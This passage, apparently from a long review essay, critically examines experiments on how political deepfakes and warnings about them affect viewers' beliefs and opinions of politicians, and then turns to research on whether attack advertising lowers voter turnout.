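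The first experiment also had a measurement problem. Half of the guilt score came from written answers, and the researchers gave a middling score to people who wrote that there were claims about a politician but nobody could confirm them. That answer describes the case accurately and is weak evidence that the person believed the video. The problem seems to have had little effect on the findings, because the researchers got comparable results from the rating questions alone, and the second experiment used only ratings.

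The study's main aim was to test whether a warning works better when viewers also have a reason to distrust the speaker. The first experiment tested this indirectly by showing the same woman speaking in either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners tend to trust foreign accents less. The results leaned slightly the other way. Participants thought Whittaker guiltier when the witness had an Indian accent, and were less inclined to think that video fake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners were better at hearing flaws in a synthetic voice when its accent was familiar, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the evidence for it is tentative.

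In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local doctor, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old convictions for fraud. Discrediting the witness and warning viewers each made Whittaker seem less guilty, but the warning had less effect when the witness was introduced as a fraudster than as a doctor. Even when viewers got both the warning and the discrediting introduction, the deepfake had about half the effect it had with the doctor and no warning. These viewers rated Whittaker's guilt roughly one standard deviation above the control group.

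One explanation is that the remedies overlap, so a warning has less effect on someone who has already dismissed the witness as a liar. Another is that the warning undermined the voiceover's praise of the witness. The voiceover was part of the flagged video, and warned participants trusted it less, particularly when it vouched for the witness. A viewer might well have wondered whether Dr Patel existed.

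If the video is fake, the woman never accused anybody, so a viewer who completely accepted the warning should have ignored her criminal record when judging whether Whittaker was driving. The published statistics imply that her record still lowered warned viewers' guilt ratings, by about half as much as it lowered those of unwarned viewers. At least some warned viewers were therefore still treating the accusation as testimony that might be genuine.

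Spearing and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the accusation lasted, because retractions had mostly repaired the reputation of the fictional John in *Did he or didn't he?*. They suggest that a hit-and-run leaves a question open, since nobody knows who was driving if Whittaker was not. The mental-model account predicts that people will keep believing the only answer they have. This is a reasonable explanation for the crash, and researchers could test it by giving participants another culprit. It doesn't explain the bribe video, which leaves no such question open.

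### Judging guilt inside a story

A more basic objection to all five experiments is that Carter, Palmer and Whittaker do not exist, so there is no fact about whether they are guilty. Participants judged an invented person from an invented video, and the researchers' warning that the video was fake was part of the same fiction.

Clark and Lewandowsky call this a "nested fiction" and accept that it may have confused people. They argue that people often judge fictional characters, and that few cinema-goers would think a character innocent of his on-screen crimes just because the film is made up. The comparison helps them less than it seems to, because a cinema-goer who knows that every frame is staged is still correct to say that the character did it. If some participants understood the question about Carter in the same way, they could have agreed that the video was a deepfake and that Carter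 was guilty without making a mistake. That would also explain the odd result in the first experiment, where people who thought the video was fake found him no less guilty than the rest did.

The researchers looked for signs of this in the written explanations and found none. But in the first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky also asked a closely related question, whether the video showed "what actually happened", and had to set the answers aside because participants had understood it in so many ways. Some complained that most of the video was bleeped out. Others said that a man describing a bribe is not the same as a video of the bribe. People who interpret "what actually happened" differently in a made-up case may also interpret "guilty" differently.

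Participants may also have wondered why anyone would show them a video and then ask about it if they were supposed to disregard it. They knew almost nothing about Carter except the confession. Outside an experiment, a voter who doubts a video can check the politician's record, read news reports, or decide not to have an opinion.

The hit-and-run study is less exposed to this objection. Its briefing described the crash separately from the video, so participants had a case to consider in which the video was one piece of evidence. The researchers also mixed the questions about Whittaker's guilt with others, such as how well the police had done, to make the purpose less obvious. The objection still partly applies, since a politician who publicly demands justice for a crime he committed is a familiar plot twist. But the control group read the same statement, so the twist could matter only if the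 video prompted people to think of it.

Most of these objections don't undermine the comparison between warned and unwarned viewers, because both groups saw the same fictional scenario. There is therefore little doubt that a prominent warning reduces reliance on a deepfake, but how much reliance remains after a warning is much less certain. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that flagging deepfakes is insufficient and that regulators should consider removing or banning them. Their results support the claim about flagging better than the policy recommendation, which also depends on how viewers react to deepfakes of real people and on the drawbacks of a ban.

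### How much reliance is reasonable?

Clark and Lewandowsky treat residual influence as an error because a video known to be fake has no connection to the facts, so viewers ought to discount it. That is right if viewers are certain the video is fake, but a warning can be mistaken. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the specific warning was false for 38 of the 72 people who received it.

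Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that an official has taken a bribe. If the video of his confession were real, the viewer would put the chance at 95%. The platform has flagged the video, and 90% of the videos it flags really are fake. Assume too that a true fake carries no information, so that if the flag is right the chance of guilt stays at 20%. The viewer should then average the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is:

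P(guilty) = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.18 + 0.095 = 27.5%

A perfectly rational viewer would end up slightly more suspicious of the official than before. In this example, the flagged video adds 7.5 points of suspicion, compared with 75 if it were real. That is 10% of the full effect, the same as the chance that the flag is wrong. Whatever the starting figures, the share of the effect that should remain equals the viewer's doubt about the flag, provided that, without the flag, the viewer would have been sure the video was real.

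By that standard, a residual of 37% would be reasonable for people who thought there was a 37% chance that the flag was wrong. This is a big simplification, because it treats points on the rating scale as probabilities. Still, warned viewers in the second experiment rated the video only as "probably" a deepfake on average, and their doubts could justify part of the effect.

Doubts about the warning's accuracy probably don't justify all of the viewers' reliance on the video. A 27.5% chance of guilt still means the official is probably innocent. With the same starting figures, the flag would have to be wrong 40% of the time before guilt became as likely as innocence, yet 47% of the people who saw the flagged deepfake rated Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason. Viewers' answers were also inconsistent. Unwarned viewers could not tell whether the video was fake but thought Carter was probably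 guilty, and the generic warning sharply lowered the guilt rating without changing views on whether the video was fake. If people had been weighing the chance of a fake, both answers would have changed together.

Much of a deepfake's effect can remain after a warning either because the warning works poorly or because viewers were already sceptical. The remaining effect in the hit-and-run study looks even harder to justify, because viewers who accepted that the content was "likely" false should have been less than 50% confident in it. But if unwarned viewers were only 70% sure that the witness was real, and the warning lowered that to 45%, then 45/70, or 64%, of the original effect should remain.

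*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) makes the same argument about written corrections. It uses a formal model of how people should weigh two conflicting reports to show that some continued belief can be correct when neither source is completely reliable. Many of the 101 participants accepted the model's assumptions, but very few updated their beliefs as it prescribed. An earlier conference paper, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019), reported that when participants stated how probable the original claim was, they gave it up more completely than the model recommended, yet they still relied on it when they answered questions about the story.

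That may be why an experiment with a very similar accusation came out differently. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, had 200 Americans read about a politician accused of bribery by one prosecutor and cleared by another. They asked directly how likely the bribe was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief rose by about eight points after the accusation and returned to its starting level after the correction, whether or not participants shared the politician's party. But the written accusation had such a small effect that little of it could persist. If 37% of the rise had survived, that would have been three points, too few to detect reliably with about 65 people in each group. A filmed confession is far more persuasive, so the same fraction is easier to detect and does more damage.

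The assumption that a video carries no information if it really is fake may also be wrong. A viewer might reason that people forge confessions from officials who already have a bad name. If that raises the chance of guilt after a correct flag from 20% to, say, 25%, the final answer is 32%. Or the viewer might reason that an opponent with real evidence would not need to forge any. If that lowers the chance to 15%, the final answer is 23%. Which inference is better depends on who made the fake and why, and the warnings in these experiments included neither.

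Viewers also need to know who flagged the video as fake. A fact-checker with a good record deserves more trust than the person in the video, since politicians can benefit from calling genuine footage fake, as Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. Participants in the bribe experiments saw only an unsigned warning that seemed to come from a social media platform. To test whether viewers reasonably doubted the warning or were influenced by the video despite believing it was fake, researchers could show some of them the original footage with the first actor's face. If those viewers stopped relying on the confession, doubt about the warning would mostly explain why the others relied on it. If they still thought Carter was guilty, such doubt could not explain their belief.

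## Do detected fakes damage real politicians, and for how long?

Most voters already know something about a leading politician, whereas nobody could have known anything about Carter, Palmer or Whittaker. That knowledge should make a fake easier to spot. It may also give people an opinion to return to once they stop thinking about the video.

Few researchers have followed viewers long enough to learn whether any damage to a politician lasts. Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues followed them for most of a week in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026).

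### A week with two fake speeches

In 2021, more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands were randomly assigned to watch either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. They completed a survey at the start, another two days later and a final one three days after that. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House of Representatives, sympathised with the Capitol rioters and suggested that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech about protecting Dutch traditions. Both deepfakes clearly contradicted what the public knew of the politicians.

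Viewers in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought worse of Pelosi and Buma after watching the fakes. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so the damage may have been small or large. American participants who saw the video twice thought even worse of Pelosi, though they found it no more believable.

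The damage stopped at the politician. Americans who watched Pelosi defend the rioters did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

Supporters' opinions fell the most, partly because people who already disliked Pelosi or Buma could hardly think worse of them. The scripts probably explain some of the difference too, because a speech that betrays the politician's own side offends supporters more than opponents. A Democrat who hears Pelosi side with the rioters hears something offensive from a politician she trusted, while a Republican with some sympathy for them might even like the speech. Thorson's belief echoes, by contrast, appeared by one account only among the opposing party's voters, who could easily believe an allegation about dirty money.

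The comparison group watched a genuine speech instead of the fake, and that speech could have improved their opinion of the speaker. If it did, the gap between the groups exaggerates the harm, perhaps most among supporters, who were the most likely to enjoy the real speech.

### Doubting a video and detecting a fake

Even if viewers find a fake unconvincing on average, the fall in a politician's ratings may come entirely from those who believed it. Suppose one viewer in five believes the Pelosi video and rates her 20 points lower on a 100-point scale, while nobody else changes their rating. Her average rating falls by four points even though most viewers doubted the video, but it does not fall among those who detected the fake.

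People can also distrust a video without suspecting that it is fake. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, showed each participant one of three deepfakes of Pelosi and asked them to write down their thoughts, without mentioning credibility. In the plausible version, she said that Democrats and Republicans should come closer together, which resembled things she had really said. In the other two, she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans. People who distrusted the plausible video mostly thought that Pelosi was insincere, and apparently accepted the footage as real. Participants raised doubts about the footage itself in response to the implausible videos. A low credibility rating can therefore be partly a judgement on the politician, which would help explain why it goes together with a low opinion of her.

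A better test comes from the participants who read a fact-check correcting the 2021 videos straight after watching them. According to Petrova, the fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. This suggests that the damage did not depend on viewers believing the videos. But few people may have believed them in the first place, which weakens this evidence. In the example above, a fact-check that persuaded half of the believers would recover only two points of Pelosi's rating, which a survey could easily miss.

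### Why an implausible fake can do more harm

An earlier experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), varied how far a deepfake of a prominent Democrat departed from what the politician might really say. Viewers found a realistic deepfake with plausible content much more credible than those with implausible content, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician's standing.

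The scripts for the three Pelosi videos suggest a simple explanation for this apparent paradox. A plausible statement is one the politician might well have made, so it gives people little reason to change their opinion. To make a statement implausible, the researchers had to have Pelosi say something out of character, and such remarks also tend to be more offensive. The greater offence may outweigh the loss of credibility. If so, implausibility does no damage of its own, and an absurd but inoffensive fake would not change the politician's rating.

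Christopher Lucas, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, expects sensational fakes to do less harm. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) asked people to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news videos. Only 21% identified a short fake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. Lucas infers from this that a more controversial deepfake is less credible, "diminishing its potential to cause political scandal" (Washington University in St. Louis, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*).

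The point about credibility agrees with the Amsterdam findings. The inference about harm holds only if a fake must be credible to do damage, and the experiment with 1,187 people is evidence against that for attitudes. Lucas may still be right about scandal, which needs journalists and rival politicians to treat the event as real, and they would soon find out that Trump had not resigned. But viewers can come to like a politician less even if journalists and rivals never treat the event as real.

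### Three ways to falsify one interview

The studies of the Pelosi and Buma fakes mainly measured how viewers felt about the politician. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025), an Austrian experiment, also measured belief. It used three misleading Facebook posts based on an interview in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke about the importance of Christian values in Europe. All three had a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One post showed the unaltered clip. Another showed a *cheapfake*, a video altered with ordinary editing tools, which spliced in audio from other interviews so that she appeared to say that Christian refugees were welcome. The third showed a deepfake, for which a voice imitator recorded a statement that Christian refugees were "particularly welcome" and a phone app matched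 von der Leyen's lips to it.

Each of the 802 participants saw one of these posts or the genuine clip with an accurate caption. All averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

| What participants saw | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
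| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.37 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The deepfake was by far the least credible version. Still, people who saw it were more inclined than the comparison group to believe that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees, and they rated her integrity lower (both d = 0.30). The cheapfake had a slightly larger effect on belief (d = 0.44), but the difference between the two fakes could be due to chance.

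Only the deepfake lowered her integrity rating by a statistically significant amount. But the ratings for the deepfake and the cheapfake were just 0.21 points apart, a gap chance could easily produce, so this doesn't show that the deepfake was more harmful. The false caption may also have hurt her, since its effects were in the same direction, though too small to distinguish from zero.

Weikmann and colleagues also tested whether a post's perceived credibility explained the false belief, and found no sign that it did. Because the fakes had clearly changed credibility, this result implies that participants who found a post credible were hardly more likely to hold the false belief than those who did not. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a gullible minority produces the whole effect. But the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they ran it only for belief,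 not for her integrity rating.

Answers to the belief question can be interpreted in more than one way. The question was a single item, worded much like an earlier one about what the post had contained, so some people may have reported what they had just heard rather than what they believed. Others may have recognised the deepfake as an exaggeration but reasonably suspected that it exaggerated something true, since von der Leyen belongs to a Christian democratic party and even the genuine clip showed her stressing Europe's Christian character. The comparison group, at 3.47, was not far below the middle of the scale.

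The posts had no detectable effect on belief in three broader claims, such as the claim that refugees from Christian countries enjoy special benefits under EU rules. As with Pelosi and the riot, people drew conclusions about the speaker but did not change their wider beliefs.

The damage again depended on the viewer. In another unplanned analysis, participants with stronger anti-immigration views judged von der Leyen more harshly after the deepfake, although they found it no more credible than other participants did. They may simply have disliked hearing her welcome refugees of any religion.

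### Effects on voting intentions

There is less evidence on whether fakes change how people vote than on whether they lower opinions of a politician. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) ran an experiment with 2,085 participants on fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos worsened people's attitudes and emotions towards an innocent politician and changed their voting intentions. But the politician was fictitious, as Weikmann and colleagues point out, so participants had no long-standing loyalty for the videos to overcome.

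*An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025) tested deepfakes of real Irish politicians. The researchers, at University College Cork, asked a first-year undergraduate to make the most convincing deepfakes he could with tools he found online. The fakes illustrated invented but plausible stories about Simon Harris, a leading member of the government, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. The 443 participants read or watched one false story between two true ones. After each story, they said whether they remembered the event and how much they agreed with statements such as "I would vote for [politician] if I could".

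Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text*, reports that 6% of participants who read a text version remembered events that had never happened, compared with 14% of those who got a homemade audio or video version and 25% of those who saw a better video from a paid service. The effect on voting intentions depended on the target. Murphy and colleagues report that intentions fell by up to 20% in some cases. Hedrih gives larger falls for Harris, 23% for the paid-service video and 31% for the audio, and no fall for McDonald. These percentages measure changes in how strongly people agreed with a statement, so a 20% fall does not mean that a fifth of Harris's voters would stop supporting him.

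The figures are also imprecise, because the 443 people were divided between two stories and at least three formats, which leaves an average of at most about 74 people per group. That is too imprecise to conclude that audio does more harm than video, or that something about McDonald protected her.

A larger study from the same university found smaller effects. More than 2,000 people saw a damaging statement about housing from Harris, McDonald or Micheál Martin. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories of interviews* reports that voting intention fell 4% after a deepfake and 13% after the same story in text.

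Neither Irish study shows what happens to voting intentions once people know that a story is fake. Participants answered the voting questions before anyone suggested that a story might be fake. When participants in the smaller study were then asked which stories were false, over three-quarters identified the fake one, but a third also labelled a true story false. Some may have been suspicious from the start, while others worked it out only because they were asked. The results are therefore good evidence that a fake can reduce willingness to vote for a politician, at least briefly, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a detected fake.

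### When fact-checks repair the damage

In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes eliminated it. Petrova reports that fact-checks of the Pelosi and Buma videos did not help the politicians' reputations. Both teams measured attitudes, so different outcome measures cannot explain the disagreement.

Familiarity might explain the difference. Dan's participants had never heard of the politician, and they may have learned from the fact-check that the only bad thing they knew about him or her was false. But even unknown politicians may not recover fully. Cohen's invented candidates still had lower ratings after a refutation, with about 30% of the original drop remaining. That is broadly consistent with Dan's finding that fact-checks remove most of the harm, and it leaves the Pelosi and Buma result as the exception.

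The type of scandal is another possible explanation. A fact-check can establish that a bribe or an affair never happened. But a hateful speech is unpleasant to hear, and the viewer has already heard it by the time the correction arrives. Dan's prejudice videos would make a good test. If fact-checks repaired the damage from those as well as from the alleged corruption, that would count against this explanation.

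The corrections themselves may have differed in a way that matters more. In the 2021 experiment, they refuted the videos' statements point by point, as professional fact-checkers do. That is a sensible way to answer a false claim about immigration, but it is less suited to clearing Buma, because a reader can learn that an anti-immigrant argument is wrong and still think Buma made it. To restore his reputation, a correction has to show that he never gave the speech, preferably with evidence of who made the video.

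The experiment may also have been too small to detect a partial repair. Suppose the fakes lowered ratings by d = 0.30, as the deepfake of von der Leyen did, and the fact-check undid half of that. Reliably detecting the resulting difference of 0.15 would take about 700 people in each group. Three thousand participants, spread over two countries and at least four versions of the experiment, would leave closer to 400 per group. The fact-checks could therefore have repaired a fair amount of the damage in each country without producing a statistically significant result.

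The most likely explanation seems to be an ill-fitting correction combined with limited numbers, though this is a guess. Researchers could test it by showing people the same fake of a well-known politician, then giving half of them a rebuttal of the speech and the other half proof that the speech never took place.

General advice helped much less than either kind of fact-check. Tips on questioning sources, which some participants read before watching the Pelosi and Buma videos, had almost no measurable effect. Barari and colleagues likewise found that information about deepfakes and reminders to think about accuracy sometimes reduced the effects, but only somewhat.

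### How long the damage lasts

Most deepfake experiments cannot answer this question. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies from before April 2024, and at least ten of the experiments measured their outcomes immediately after the video.

By the last survey in the 2021 experiment, the damage to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded. Participants who saw the fake only at the start took that survey five days later. The harm to Cohen's invented candidates, by contrast, was the same size after two days as after half an hour. The reason may be that people drift back towards a settled opinion, which they cannot have of a candidate they first encountered two days ago. If so, a little-known challenger would suffer for longer than a national leader, but no experiment has compared the two.

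Weikmann and colleagues also raise the possibility of a *sleeper effect*, in which people first dismiss a message because it is not credible, then forget why they dismissed it but remember the content. The harm would then grow with time. The harm to attitudes toward Pelosi and Buma faded instead, which counts against a sleeper effect. However, a week may be too short for one to appear, and it could still occur for beliefs, which people lose track of more easily than their opinion of a famous politician.

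Murphy and colleagues also followed up their Irish participants, whom they had told at the end of the first session which story was false. A week later, in a second study with 300 people, they found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. Hedrih reports that 86% to 92% could identify the earlier fake.

This result is reassuring, but few voters will receive this kind of correction. The researchers who told participants that the story was false had made it up themselves, so participants had no reason to doubt them. Some of Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers may have kept relying on a flagged confession because they were unsure about the anonymous warning. The Irish result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the effect might have faded in a week without any debriefing.

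Experiments also provide favourable conditions for recovery. The participants watched a fake once or twice, and then nobody brought it up again. In a campaign, opponents can repost the clip and journalists can replay it while explaining that it is fake. The damage to Pelosi was deeper after a second viewing, which suggests that this repetition hurts the politician even if it convinces nobody. If a fake appears on the weekend before an election, its effect has to last only two or three days to influence the vote, so a recovery by the following Friday would come too late.

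### What AI adds

Political forgery is much older than AI, and several of these experiments compared deepfakes with simpler fakes. Barari and colleagues ran the largest, with 5,724 American respondents in the autumn of 2020. Participants scrolled through a feed of real news about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, audio clip, text story or comic impersonation. Others contained an attack ad or no extra item. The deepfake and the text each deceived 42% of the people who saw them, and the audio deceived 44% of its listeners. The deepfake worsened attitudes to Warren slightly more than the audio and text did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

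The evidence comparing deepfakes with cheapfakes, which are made with ordinary editing rather than AI, is fairly consistent. Dan found that the two did similar damage, and the Austrian experiment found no reliable difference in their effects on belief or attitude.

It is less clear whether video does more damage than text. Dan's text-only fakes did no substantial damage, while in the larger Irish study the text did more damage than the video. Perhaps people want to see some proof before they think badly of an unfamiliar politician, but a short news item is enough when they know the politician and the issue. That would fit both results, but it remains speculation because the experiments differ in so many other ways. Two surveys of over 7,500 people in 2021, which compared genuine political videos with their transcripts, suggest that the format matters modestly. As Tech Policy Press' *Video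 may be more believable than text but not necessarily more persuasive* explains, people can be more willing to believe that a video is genuine without being much more persuaded by its message.

All these fakes were made with older tools. Actors voiced Pelosi and Buma, both of their videos had small visual glitches, and the von der Leyen deepfake was made with a consumer app. Better fakes will deceive more people, but their effect on viewers who know they are fake is harder to predict. If the harm comes from hearing a familiar politician say something repellent, more lifelike fakes could do more harm. But the least credible version of von der Leyen's interview did at least as much damage as the others, so realism may matter less once viewers no longer trust the footage.

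AI has made forgery easier. An undergraduate with no training produced material that planted false memories of real politicians, and the version that planted the most false memories required only a paid subscription or fee. More candidates can expect to be targeted, including local ones whom voters barely know. A fake might hurt these candidates for longer.

But campaigns have cheaper and safer ways to damage an opponent. In the Warren experiment, the deepfake did not worsen attitudes toward her significantly more than a conventional attack ad did.

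## Does attack advertising lower turnout in laboratory and survey research?

"King James" is an attack ad as well as a deepfake. *Attack advertising* means campaign messages that criticise an opponent, whether truthfully or not. Political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether it keeps people from voting, and their research is much less one-sided than press coverage of the question. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) cites a survey of 186 newspaper and magazine articles on the subject from 2000 to 2005, in which 65% of the articles concluded that negative campaigning depresses turnout and 6% that it might increase it.

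### Why turnout might fall or rise

The *demobilisation hypothesis* is that attack advertisements make people think worse of the candidates and of politics, until voting no longer seems worth the effort. Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996), in *Going Negative*, describe three ways this could happen. An attack may discourage the target's supporters, who find it easier to stay at home than to vote for the attacker. It may put people off both candidates. Or a long and bitter campaign may weaken people's sense that voting is a duty and that the process is legitimate.

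The first route helps the attacker because only the target's supporters drop out. Under the second, the attacker gains little or nothing, since some of the attacker's own supporters drop out too. The third involves *political efficacy*, a person's belief that they can understand and influence politics and that officials will respond. If a campaign damages that belief, the effect could outlast the election.

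The opposite view is that attacks raise turnout. Kahn and Kenney (1999), in *Do Negative Campaigns Mobilize or Suppress Turnout?*, argue that criticism stands out because most of what people hear is positive, and that voters care more about avoiding a bad outcome than about securing a good one. For example, a warning that a candidate would cut pensions gives a pensioner a reason to vote. They also cite Finkel and Geer, who argue that negative ads teach people about politics and make them care more about who wins. The American Political Science Association's explainer *Do (Nasty) Campaigns Mobilize?* calls the two positions "pessimistic" and "optimistic".

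### The 1994 experiments

The debate grew after Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994) published *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*. Their participants, residents of southern California, watched a recorded 15-minute local newscast with a campaign ad in the commercial break, as described in a student newspaper report, *Negative ads turns voters away from polls, study says* (McElroy, 1996). The ads were about real candidates, and the researchers kept the pictures and sound the same and changed only the tone, so that one version promoted the sponsor and the other attacked the opponent. The design was clever because real attack ads also tend to differ from positive ones in music, images and subject matter.

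People who saw the attack ad were about five percentage points less likely to say they intended to vote. They also had less faith that politicians and elections respond to people like them.

The five points are the difference between the effect of a negative ad and that of a positive one. Ansolabehere and Iyengar believe that positive ads encourage people to vote, so the attack may account for only part of the difference. For example, if the positive ad raised intentions to vote by two and a half points, the attack lowered them by two and a half.

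The estimate is also imprecise. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Negative Ads Really Hurt?* reports 1,655 participants. Even if half had seen the positive ad and half the negative one, the margin of error on a simple comparison would have been nearly five points either way. Statistical adjustments for factors such as age and past voting can narrow that margin, but the true effect could still have been much smaller or larger than five points.

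The fall in efficacy fits the demobilisation hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because an ad can make people more cynical and less keen to vote without the cynicism causing the reluctance. Wattenberg and Brians's 1996 working paper, *Negative Campaign Advertising*, cites earlier research in which cynicism had no independent effect on turnout. If that is right, many people who are cynical about politicians still vote.

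### The 1992 Senate races

Because a fall in stated intentions might not carry over to an election, Ansolabehere and colleagues also compared the 34 Senate contests of 1992. They classed a race as negative if both candidates relied heavily on attacks, positive if both largely avoided them, and mixed if it fell in between. Turnout was 57% of the voting-age population in the positive races and 49.7% in the negative ones. Adjusting for other differences between the states reduced the gap to 4.5 points, very close to the experimental result. *Roll-off*, the share of people who vote for president but skip the Senate race on the same ballot, was 3.3% in the positive races and 6% in the negative ones.

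Wattenberg and Brians checked these figures against official returns and found many errors. Roll-off in Ohio, for example, was 9.4% in the original data but 2.8% in the official returns, probably because the researchers had left out votes for minor Senate candidates. For Alaska, the two sets of figures could agree only if nearly a third of absentee voters had skipped the Senate race. Wattenberg and Brians called the analysis "hopelessly flawed" and recommended that the profession disregard it.

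| Tone of the race | Turnout, original data | Turnout, official returns | Roll-off, original data | Roll-off, official returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57.0% | 58.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Mixed | 52.4% | 50.3% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Negative | 49.7% | 51.8% | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The corrections shrink the roll-off gap between positive and negative races from 2.7 points to 0.8. They hardly change the turnout gap, which was 7.3 points in the original data and is 7.1 in the official returns. However, turnout in mixed races no longer falls between that of positive and negative races.

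It is unclear whether tone caused the gap in turnout. Turnout was lowest in the former Confederate states, which included four of the 15 states with negative races and none of the 12 with positive races. It was highest in states that allowed registration on election day or did not require registration. When Wattenberg and Brians controlled for these two factors, the relationship between tone and turnout was no longer statistically significant. But with so few states, a real effect of two or three percentage points could easily fail to reach significance.

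In *Replicating Experiments Using Aggregate and Survey Data* (Ansolabehere, Iyengar and Simon, 1999), the original team reanalysed the Senate races and stood by their conclusion. Brooks (2006), in *The Resilient Voter*, found it hard to say who was right because the critics' methods differed so much from those of the original study. She reanalysed the races using several sets of adjustments and, according to Lau and colleagues' summary, found that turnout was 1% to 3% higher where the campaign was more positive. That makes the original estimate look too high, but it doesn't show that tone made no difference. Thirty-four elections in a single year probably cannot settle the question, whichever adjustments a researcher uses.

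### Surveys of people who remember the ads

Wattenberg and Brians also used the 1992 American National Election Study, a large survey conducted before and after the presidential election. Interviewers asked people what they remembered about any campaign ads they had seen on television. Among people who complained about too much negative advertising, 82% later said they had voted, compared with 76% of those who made no such complaint. Among people who recalled a particular attack ad, the figure was 84%. The difference was larger among people who usually vote less. Of those who had not finished high school, 61% reported voting if they had commented on negative ads and 45% if they had not.

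People who follow politics closely are more likely both to remember an ad and to vote, so a link between remembering attack ads and voting may not mean that attacks mobilise. Memory is also a poor guide to whether someone saw an ad. Iyengar and Simon (2000), in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, report that in the advertising experiments over half the people who watched an ad could not recall it some 30 minutes later.

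Wattenberg and Brians adjusted for interest in the campaign, education, newspaper reading and other factors, and recall still predicted voting. However, their table of results gives a reason for caution that they do not discuss. The statistical model allowed the association to differ between people interviewed in September and people interviewed later. For the September group, the coefficient was 0.646, which means that commenting on negative ads nearly doubled the odds of voting. For the later group, the two relevant coefficients nearly cancel:

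0.646 − 0.570 = 0.076

That is an increase in the odds of about 8%, which is close to zero. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if recall mainly indicates interest in politics. Only people who follow politics closely notice the ads in September, whereas almost everybody has seen some by late October.

In their 1999 reply, Ansolabehere and colleagues tried to separate the effect of seeing an ad from the effect of being interested enough to remember it. They first predicted each person's recall from factors that should affect recall but have no direct influence on whether the person votes. They then tested whether this predicted recall was associated with higher or lower turnout. The earlier result reversed, and people who recalled negative ads now appeared less likely to vote. The same survey therefore supported both sides, depending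 on whether one assumed that the factors had no other connection to voting. Nobody could check that assumption directly, and political scientists seldom agree that anyone has found factors that satisfy it.

Paul Freedman and Ken Goldstein estimated how many attack ads each person had probably seen without relying on their memory of the ads. They combined what people said about their television viewing with data on where and when campaigns ran ads. Someone who watched the news every day in a city full of attack ads would get a high score, even if they had forgotten the ads. Lau and colleagues, who call the measure very sophisticated, describe its use in a survey of 290 people during the 1997 election for governor of Virginia. Greater exposure was associated with higher reported turnout (d = 0.24) and very slightly lower efficacy (d = −0.05). In 2002, Goldstein and Freedman applied the approach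 to the 1996 presidential election and again concluded that negative advertising stimulated turnout.

Their measure is better than recall, but exposure is still not random, because campaigns buy airtime where the race is close and during programmes that likely voters watch. Researchers can adjust for how close the race is and for viewing habits, but probably not for everything campaigns know about an audience.

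### Fair criticism and mudslinging

Kahn and Kenney thought earlier researchers had failed to separate tough but fair criticism of a senator's record, which voters might welcome, from smears, which might disgust them. To test this, they studied the 30 contested Senate races of 1990, using 183 television ads, 2,400 newspaper articles and a survey of 2,256 people. To avoid judging for themselves which campaigns had gone too far, they interviewed the campaign managers and counted a race as mudslinging if a manager volunteered that the opponent's main theme, or the news coverage, was a smear. The accusations seem to have been fairly accurate, since 73% of the accused managers admitted mudslinging had been their main theme.

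Kahn and Kenney found that people were more likely to report voting when the ads and the news contained more criticism, and less likely when there was more mudslinging. Their logistic coefficients imply that someone with a 60% chance of voting would have about a 53% chance if mudslinging rose from none to the top of their scale, and about a 67% chance if the share of critical paragraphs in the news rose from 2% to 16%, the full range they observed. Independents, people with little interest in politics and people who knew little about it reacted most, while committed partisans hardly reacted at all.

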